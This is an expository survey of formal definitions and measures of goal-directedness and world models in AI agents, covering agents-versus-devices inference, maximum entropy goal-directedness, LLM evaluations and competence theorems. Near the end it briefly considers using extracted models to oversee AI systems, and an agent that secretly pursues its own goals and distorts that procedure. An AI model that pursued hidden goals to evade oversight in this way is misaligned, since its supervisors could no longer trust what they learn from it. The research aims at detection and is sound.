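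Measuring speed also helps with the thermostat, because we can report how fast each system adapts without deciding which one is "the" agent. A person who feels cold puts on a coat within minutes, whereas a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Similarly, a thermostat never adapts by itself, but a company that makes thermostats might adapt its next model within a year. However, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues don't combine their measures into a single score, and they leave open how the dimensions of agency relate to each other.

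The method is also hard to apply in practice. Kenton estimated that its running time grows with the square of the number of variables. But for each pair of variables, the basic version tries every combination of settings for the variables it holds fixed, which makes 262,144 combinations when there are twenty yes-or-no variables. Everitt was not very worried by this, because the main value of the work is to make informal arguments precise, and that only requires that someone could run the experiment in principle.

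MacDermott and colleagues consider the impracticality a disadvantage and offer a graded measure that researchers can calculate for small problems. They acknowledge that it covers only the conditions in which they observe a system. Two goals may predict the system's behaviour equally well under those conditions, and interventions like Kenton and colleagues' could show which goal still predicts it when conditions change.

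## Goal-directedness as how well a goal predicts behaviour

You can often predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that the computer wants to win, but predicting it from the physics of its circuits would be hopeless. Dennett calls the first method the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. The second method, the *physical stance*, uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In Dennett's view, we are justified in treating a system as an agent when this helps us predict it.

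It is less clear what we can conclude about a system from a successful prediction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. On either view, we need to know how much a goal helps us predict the system's behaviour, but the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed gives only a yes-or-no answer.

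### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour. A *device* explanation states directly how the system's outputs depend on its inputs. An *agent* explanation states a goal and assumes that the system mostly does whatever best serves that goal.

A falling stone is easier to explain as a device. Supposing that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws predict the parabola without any goal. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. It is still easier to explain as an agent, because a mechanical description of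 it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. For the same reason, a large table of stored chess moves is easier to explain as an agent.

To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes's rule. They start with even odds, and calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent explanations gave to the observed actions, averaged over possible goals, and D is the same for the device explanations, averaged over possible rules. If A is 9 in a million and D is 1 in a million, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

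"Agents and Devices" tests this on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanations have four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allow for mistakes. In the device explanations, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the object. The table gives the surprise of each path under both kinds of explanation, using natural logarithms. Lower surprise means that the explanation predicts the path better.

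| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 that the object is an agent. The object that takes the slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few device rules would lead there. The object whose path has two destinations counts as an agent only because the agent explanation allowed its goal to change on the way. With a single fixed goal, the path's surprise under the agent explanation was 92.1, which would have favoured the device explanation.

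For the random path, the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the object is a device. But guessing each move at random would have given a surprise of 138.6, so neither explanation predicts anything. Because the method only compares the two explanations with each other, it can strongly favour one even when both are useless.

The results also depend on which goals and rules are on the list. The object that turns at walls might have the goal of avoiding them, but that was not one of the four goals listed. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge.

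Including every computable rule, with more weight on shorter ones, is not a satisfactory way to remove this dependence, because one such rule is a program that contains a goal and a method of planning for it. The planning method has a fixed length, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed a fixed amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for their running time, which gives less weight to devices that plan. Agent explanations incur no such penalty for their planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complex goals, though someone still has to decide how heavy it should be.

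### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues leave out the device explanations and measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions. They call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

Their main example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. There is no ice this time, so the mouse gets the cheese whenever it moves towards it. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and we want to know how strongly it is directed at getting cheese.

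We first need to predict how a mouse with this goal would behave. Real agents make mistakes, and we don't know in advance how many. So for each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. They measure randomness by *entropy*, the average surprise of the policy's actions. Here, the most random policies move towards the cheese with the same probability *q* whether it is on the left or the right. A mouse could match the 80% success rate of *q* = 0.8 by always getting the cheese on the left and getting it 60% of the time on the right. But nothing in the goal explains that difference, so the most random policies don't include it.

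We then find the model policy that best predicts the mouse's actions, and compare its predictions with those of a uniformly random choice. In full, the goal-directedness of a policy π towards a utility function *U* is

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log₂ *m*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) − log₂(1/*n*ₜ))].

Here *m* is one of the most random policies for *U*, and we choose the one that gives the highest score. At step *t*, the system observes *o*ₜ and takes action *a*ₜ, one of *n*ₜ available actions. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

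For the mouse, the best *q* is 0.8. The average log-probability of its actions is then 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. A uniform choice between two actions gives −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits.

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best prediction | Uniform prediction | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.72 | −1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.72 | −1 | 0.28 |
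| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, so a high score doesn't show that a system is good at achieving the goal. This happens because the model policies include some that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, since missing the cheese every time by accident would be just as strange as getting it every time. Anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when a policy does worse than a random one. The unsigned score has some appeal for safety, since people would want to know about a system that reliably did the opposite of what they wanted.

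A system can also be predictable without being goal-directed. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time. It scores 0 because assuming it wants cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour.

When a system makes several decisions in a row, the most random policies choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where the value takes later steps into account. β represents how rational the policy is. When β is 0, the policy chooses uniformly. A large positive β makes it nearly optimal, and a negative β makes it avoid the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the best prediction comes from the β at which the model policy scores as well on the goal, on average, as the system does. A program can therefore find this β by raising it when the model scores lower than the system and lowering it when the model scores higher.

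Adjusting β also keeps the score from depending on the units of utility. If we double every utility, halving β gives the same policy and the same score. MEG adapts an older method, and a naive use of that method would keep β at 1. The mouse that always finds the cheese would then score 0.82 bits if cheese had a utility of 1 and its absence −1, but 0.97 bits if we doubled both utilities.

The other properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove follow fairly directly from the definition. The score is never negative, because the uniform policy is always one of the model policies. Its maximum is the sum of log₂ *n*ₜ over all the decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If a system can't affect its utility, every policy has the same expected utility, so the uniform policy is the only model policy and the score is 0. A constant utility function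 gives a score of 0 for the same reason, so it can't make every system look like an agent.

### Unknown goals

We often don't know which goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases, we can choose some variables the system might care about and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to consider, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or doesn't care.

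The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for all three of those utility functions, but a full bit if the variable is the square where it ends up. If the variables include a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, which is the triviality problem again. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. A system may also get a low score because the chosen variables leave out the one its goal concerns. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of such evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

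They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. This is because we can give each possible state tomorrow a utility equal to the expected utility of the state it leads to next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal before it is reached.

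MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind pushes it an extra square upwards. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. To search for unknown goals, they represented the utility function with a small neural network and adjusted the network to raise the score.

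In one experiment, they gave optimal policies larger and larger goals. The scores use natural logarithms.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Highest score the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward generally fell as the task got easier, though it rose slightly at the end. When many policies do well, success is weaker evidence that a system was trying to succeed. Scores in the right-hand column stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the actual reward did. In the first row, the utility function found by the network scored lower than the actual reward. A search like this can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest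 possible score.

In the other experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, the score for the actual reward was 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy in the first row of the table. The network's utility function still scored 26.1. With 50% random moves, the two scores were 0.2 and 2.9. The score for the actual reward probably drops so sharply because the model policies rarely make mistakes that lose a lot of reward, while a random move is as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a turn. So two systems that make equally many mistakes can get very different scores, depending on which mistakes they make.

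Because MEG compares a goal only with chance, a system can also score highly when its behaviour can be explained without a goal. Suppose we treat the direction a ball rolls at each moment as its decision. In a valley, the ball always rolls towards the bottom, so the goal of being at the bottom predicts its decisions perfectly and the ball gets the highest possible score. But the rule "it rolls downhill" predicts them equally well without mentioning a goal. Orseau and colleagues' method can take this rule into account if it is on the list of devices.

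### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their objections modify the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good for finding it, and we can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering at random. They conclude that, under the definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

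The proofs give the opposite result. If no route leads to cheese, every policy has the same expected utility, and every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard respond in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in this maze, so all behaviours are equally directed at cheese. That is true, but the behaviours are equal because none of them is evidence of wanting cheese. The objection is still partly right, because a hungry mouse may well want cheese in an empty maze, and MEG can't detect that.

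Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine replacing the mouse with a stone. A stone can't move, so its random behaviour is the same as its optimal behaviour. If it has only one available action, its highest possible score is log₂ 1 = 0. They accept that the original results may already deal with this case.

In a third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict may depend on what it means to affect a utility function, because the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. However we draw the arrows in the causal model, though, the score is 0 because all policies have the same expected utility. The original result refers to those arrows, but its proof uses only this equality. If the goal were instead to fall in sooner, the mouse's route would matter and the score could be positive.

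Their objection about how precisely we describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. MEG gives such goals the same score unless we test the mouse in a situation where they predict different actions, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece.

MEG also tends to give more detailed goals higher scores. Adding a variable can never lower the highest score, because every utility function of the old variables is still allowed. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for any goal that concerns only cheese, but a full bit for the goal "get cheese if it is on the left and avoid it if it is on the right", which is equivalent to always going left. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could penalise complex utility functions, as Kosoy does, but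 MEG has no such penalty.

In the last example, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that each decision then depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MEG doesn't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other also has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle some of these problems, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

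We can avoid the loop by having each mouse respond to the other's previous move, since two mice that move at exactly the same time can't each respond to the other's current move. If we then hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the environment, the other's score is well defined. A bluff can count as evidence of wanting cheese if it raises the mouse's overall chance of getting some. But the score applies only against that opponent, and may change if the opponent learns. This is a serious restriction for AI systems that deal with people and each other.

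Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures like MEG show only how well a formal model fits a system, and don't reveal an underlying property of the system. They would rather watch how systems behave in realistic simulations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a measure makes the interpretation explicit, because its score is relative to a specified set of candidate goals. The two positions are closer than they sound, because MacDermott and colleagues never claimed that the score was independent of the chosen variables. Everyone who uses the same variables and environment and calculates the score correctly gets the same number.

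### Goal-directedness in trained models

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is an early attempt to measure goal-directedness inside language models. It compares choosing a policy completely at random with choosing a random reward and then finding a good policy for it. If the second method produces a policy ten times as often as the first, that policy's goal-directedness is 10. Xu and Rivera also consider *sparse* rewards, which are zero in most situations, because a policy has to look further ahead to earn them.

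Nobody can calculate this ratio for a language model, so Xu and Rivera looked for a substitute. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of a text and others from only one or ten random tokens, as a stand-in for dense and sparse rewards. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity. For copies trained on a different set of problems, the classifier still ordered the three kinds correctly, and its accuracy for copies trained on every token was above 70%.

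This shows that the training method leaves recognisable traces, but not that the classifier detects goals, because nobody had established that learning from fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can find goals, since different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Probes reading the networks' parameters identified the task no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who probed internal activity rather than parameters. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that their choice of probe may explain the result.

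Behavioural tests can mistake a lack of ability for a weak goal, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result).

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, even if the result was poor. Suppose stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model could reach 17 cm by using its abilities fully but reaches only 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

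In the simplest task used by Everitt and colleagues, a model is given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model could do, they separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

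In another task, the model gets the block heights in advance and must work out how to make two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it must also build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appear 20% of the time. The last task combines all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues ran each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

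Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when measuring the blocks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

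A model's ability did not predict its score well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower as instructed, but no better than the others when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still fell well short of its full ability. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models were just struggling with long conversations. The Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than on the full task, so length wasn't the whole explanation.

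The method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would score 1, because its carelessness would look like a lack of ability. A low score may also reflect a competing goal, such as keeping answers short, which companies often train models to do. If a task leaves no room to do better than chance, the formula divides zero by zero. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could deal with their stone and black hole, but it gives no score for either, whereas MEG gives 0. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

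Arghal and colleagues approached the same problem differently, by comparing a model's moves with the map of the grid they had decoded from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, so they attribute many of the failures to the map.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the mistakes would be correct moves on an unrelated map. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a random mistake has a good chance of being correct on some other map. Consistent with this, the decoded map accounted for 88.4% of mistakes in fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes.

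Other results are better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Once it had finished reasoning, Arghal and colleagues could predict its next move from its activity 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before it started, they could predict its first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

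To test whether the map guides the model's moves, they replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. The model chose different moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Bush and colleagues could redirect their Sokoban network by editing a single layer, but nobody has yet shown that the map decoded from this language model controls the model's moves.

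## Agents as systems competent at many goals

We can also ask whether a system could do well without an internal map of its environment. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it could, because "the world is its own best model" and a robot can react to it directly. People who disagree often cite the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which is supposed to show that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, so the agent need not model its environment.

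John Wentworth uses the term *selection theorem* for a result about what a system's internal structure must be, given how well the system performs. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt made progress towards such a result in 2024, with a theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. Levine explains the proof using an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients who have a certain gene and nobody else, while treatment B cures 40% of patients without the gene and nobody else. We vary the proportion of patients with the gene and tell the agent the proportion each time. An agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible will switch from B to A when the proportion rises past one third, because at that point each treatment cures about 27% of all patients. Someone who didn't know the cure rates could infer from the switch that A's cure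 rate among patients with the gene is twice B's among patients without it.

Other changes to the environment give similar equations. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of the type they consider, an agent with low regret under every such change determines an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. If the agent has no regret, the model is exact. But the theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the variables the utility depends on, so the agent never has to reason about a chain of consequences.

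### The competence definition

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues defines an agent that acts over many steps as a policy that takes the history so far and a goal as inputs, and is competent at a large set of goals. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer and report the fault.

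A policy meets the definition for a depth *n* and a failure rate δ if, for every goal *G* of depth at most *n*,

P(the policy achieves *G*) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best policy for *G* achieves *G*).

Suppose the robot would complete the repair 30% of the time if it tried, and find an engineer 80% of the time if it looked for one. The best policy succeeds 80% of the time. If δ is 0.25, the robot must succeed at least 60% of the time, so it has to look for the engineer. To be competent at goals with alternatives, an agent therefore needs some way of choosing between them.

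The definition assumes only a level of success, which we can measure. It doesn't assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Richens and colleagues say current AI systems don't satisfy. It also avoids the triviality problem, because we set the goals before we see what the system does.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This last assumption is a significant restriction for work on safety, since many of the accidents people worry about can't be undone.

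### Reading a model off the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove that any policy that meets the definition determines an approximate world model, meaning a probability for each possible result of each action in each state. They prove this by giving a procedure that extracts the model from the policy's choices.

Suppose we don't know how often the mouse on the icy floor ends up in the right-hand square when it tries to go right from the middle. We could let it choose between a goal that it achieves if the attempt succeeds and one that it achieves if the attempt fails. From its choice, we would learn only whether the probability of success is above or below one half. To learn more, we use a goal that involves ten attempts to go right. The mouse achieves this goal if it starts by trying to go left and then has at most *k* successes in the ten attempts, or if it starts by trying to go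 right and then has more than *k*. Between attempts, it walks back to the middle. We vary *k* and watch which way the mouse tries to go first.

If the true probability is 0.75, a perfect mouse chooses as follows.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than 7 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most 8 |

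The mouse switches at *k* = 8. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from *k* and divide by the number of attempts, which gives (8 − ½) ÷ 10 = 0.75. The estimate usually isn't exact, but more attempts make it more precise. We need only the mouse's first move for each goal, so it never has to carry out the ten attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole model.

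An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If the true probability is *p*, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the agent is competent at goals up to depth 51. That depth allows 25 attempts, because the opening move takes one subgoal and each attempt takes two. The error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1 if the agent does as well as possible on every goal, and at most √(0.5 ÷ 25), or about 0.14, if its failure rate is one half.

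These bounds are cautious. With 25 attempts, the perfect agent would switch at 12 or 13, and an agent with a failure rate of one half would switch between 11 and 14. Dividing the switching point by 25 gives estimates that are off by at most 0.02 and 0.06, respectively.

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. At a failure rate of 0.9, a goal depth of 501 brings the error bound back to 0.1. Richens and colleagues conclude that building a general agent requires learning a world model, and is at least as hard as learning that model. If a domain is too complicated to model in advance, no agent can be reliably competent in it from the start, so an agent will have to learn as it goes.

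### What a competent agent need not know

An agent can meet the definition without knowing about rare events. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in a hundred. In 25 attempts, there is a 78% chance of no accidents, so a perfect agent always bets on the lower number of accidents, just as it would if accidents were impossible. The extracted model then assigns accidents a probability of zero. Anyone using such a model to check an AI's plans would have to test the AI on much longer goals to find out what it knows about rare disasters.

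An agent with only immediate goals needs no model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve straight after its first action, its policy puts no limit on any of the probabilities. If the mouse has to be in the right-hand square at the next step and tries to go right, we learn that trying right works at least as often as trying left. But the chances could be 75% and 25%, or 2% and 1%, or equal. The policy contains some information about the world, but only comparisons between actions.

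The agent also doesn't have to know what causes what among things that happen at the same time. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a light and rings a bell. An agent that can predict this can achieve any goal involving the light and the bell without knowing whether the light triggers the bell or the reverse. It would need to know which one triggers the other to cope with someone removing the bulb. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments, as in the 2024 theorem, takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

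### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of training. They extracted a model from each agent with a simpler version of the procedure, using goals of depth up to 600.

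At the greatest depth, the extracted probabilities were off by an average of 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. The error shrank as the agents became able to manage deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging because the theorem's guarantee didn't cover these agents. Each of them failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the definition.

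However, Richens and colleagues had designed all the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, though the procedure had no access to these models. After 10,000 steps, an agent would have tried each action in each state about 100 times. Frequencies estimated from that many tries are typically off by about 0.03, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' models. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an imperfect agent's beliefs quite accurately, but not how well it works on agents that weren't designed to learn a model.

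### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem applies only to deterministic policies in fully observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

For policies that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin whenever we offered it two alternatives would succeed half the time on the goals used in the proof, which is at least half as often as the best policy, but we could learn nothing about the world from its coin tosses. The guarantee is also weaker than before. With 25 attempts and a true probability of 0.5, the bound on the error rises from 0.1 to 0.18 for an agent that never falls short, and from 0.13 to 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4.

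Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can ask a deterministic agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The perfect mouse would rather bet on four successes in a row (0.75⁴ = 0.32) than on one failure (0.25), but would rather bet on one failure than on five successes in a row (0.24). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.72 and 0.76.

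The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded mouse that wanders at random will eventually make all its attempts, so it needs knowledge only for its first move, when it chooses between the alternatives. It might achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail with a time limit. It does fail if we state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can be perfect at such goals without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

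### Average competence and memory

Richens and colleagues require competence at every goal up to a certain depth. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low average regret over the either-or goals, where regret is the share of the best possible success rate that the agent misses. This is much closer to what we can measure in a real system. However, part of the error bound is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. This part is unavoidable, because an agent could do very well in most situations and very badly in a few, and still have a low average regret.

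Nayebi also proves a result about memory. Suppose the mouse smells the cheese as it enters the maze, and the smell comes from the correct side nine times in ten. The mouse then walks down a corridor that smells of nothing and has to bet on which side the cheese is. If its memory is the same wherever the smell came from, it must bet the same way in both cases, and averaged over the two it is right half the time. It could have been right 90% of the time, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. If a mouse has lower average regret than this, its memory must distinguish the two cases.

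The theorem shows only that the two smells must leave the mouse in different internal states, which could take any form. Nayebi draws larger conclusions from the same argument. If the right bet depends on which of several conditions the agent is in, its memory must track the condition, which Nayebi compares to the way emotions influence behaviour across many tasks. If the tests fall into separate blocks, the memory must keep the distinctions needed for each block, which Nayebi calls *informational modularity*. But an undivided memory that kept all the distinctions would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has separate modules.

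Another limitation of bets on what the agent will observe is that they don't generally reveal its probabilities on their own. An agent bets on an event whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning, which is how we found the chess player's utility for a draw. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1%, the bound rises to 0.15.

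### How many bits a policy contains

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate exactly how much an agent with only one goal can tell us about its environment. The agent sees which state it is in and always takes the same action in that state. Before we know the agent's policy, we treat every possible set of probabilities for how the environment behaves as equally likely. If the reward isn't the same in every state, learning which policy earns the most reward gives us log₂(number of actions) bits of information about the environment for each state.

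The proof uses symmetry. With 3 states and 2 actions, there are 2³ = 8 policies. If we swap what the two actions do in some of the states, an environment where one policy is best turns into an environment where another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best rules out seven eighths of the environments, which amounts to 3 bits of information about the environment.

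The best policy contains very little information compared with a full world model. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment, the policy contains about 46 bits, while a full model requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

The result also shows that the word "contains" can mislead. In some environments, the optimal policy is to take the same action everywhere. By this measure, that policy contains as much information about its environment as any other optimal policy, even though a machine with one button permanently held down could carry it out. The information comes from our knowledge that the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say they make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

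### Whether the model is inside the agent

The same caution applies to the other theorems. Someone could work out the length of the lunar month from a table of tide times, even though the table doesn't mention the moon. We could in principle store a competent policy as a table that lists an action for every combination of history and goal, and the extraction procedure would get the same model from the table as from an agent that plans. Richens and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows what it implies.

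To show that a network uses a model, we need evidence from inside it, like the evidence Bush and colleagues found when they edited the plans of their Sokoban network. Still, the behavioural procedure works on systems whose inner workings are secret, and it doesn't depend on how the system is built. It can miss an excellent model if the agent plans so badly that its choices don't reflect what it knows.

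The theorems also take the agent's goals as given. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems. In planning, we use a world model and a goal to find a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, we use a world model and a policy to find the goal. In their result, we use the goal and the policy to find the world model. Each problem takes two of the three as given, so Levine's point that behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model still holds.

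This matters if we can't be sure that a system is pursuing the goal we gave it. Suppose the mouse has its own reasons for starting to the left, and does so whenever *k* is 5 or more. The procedure would then estimate its chance of success at 0.45 instead of 0.75. This mouse doesn't meet the definition, because at *k* = 5 it chooses an 8% chance of success over a 92% chance. But we can detect this only if we already know roughly how slippery the floor is, or if we watch the mouse's attempts and count the failures. Richens and colleagues hope to use extracted models to oversee AI systems that know more than their supervisors. There, it would be hard to check whether the system was competent at our goals or pursuing its own.

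We could instead assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is right. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure then returns the agent's beliefs. This would help us find mistaken beliefs, such as those of the drone with the wrong address, but we would have to assume from the start that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it.

The procedure also takes many questions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 25 attempts, each probability takes about five questions if we search efficiently for the switch. A language-model agent accepts goals in ordinary language, so we could easily ask it these questions, but its environment has far too many states to go through one by one. If the agent's choices are random, we also have to repeat each question to estimate how often it chooses each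 option. Levine lists the number of experiments this would take for the 2024 theorem as an open problem.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question known as the *agent structure problem*. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, writes that some researchers hope to prove that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of such a theorem.

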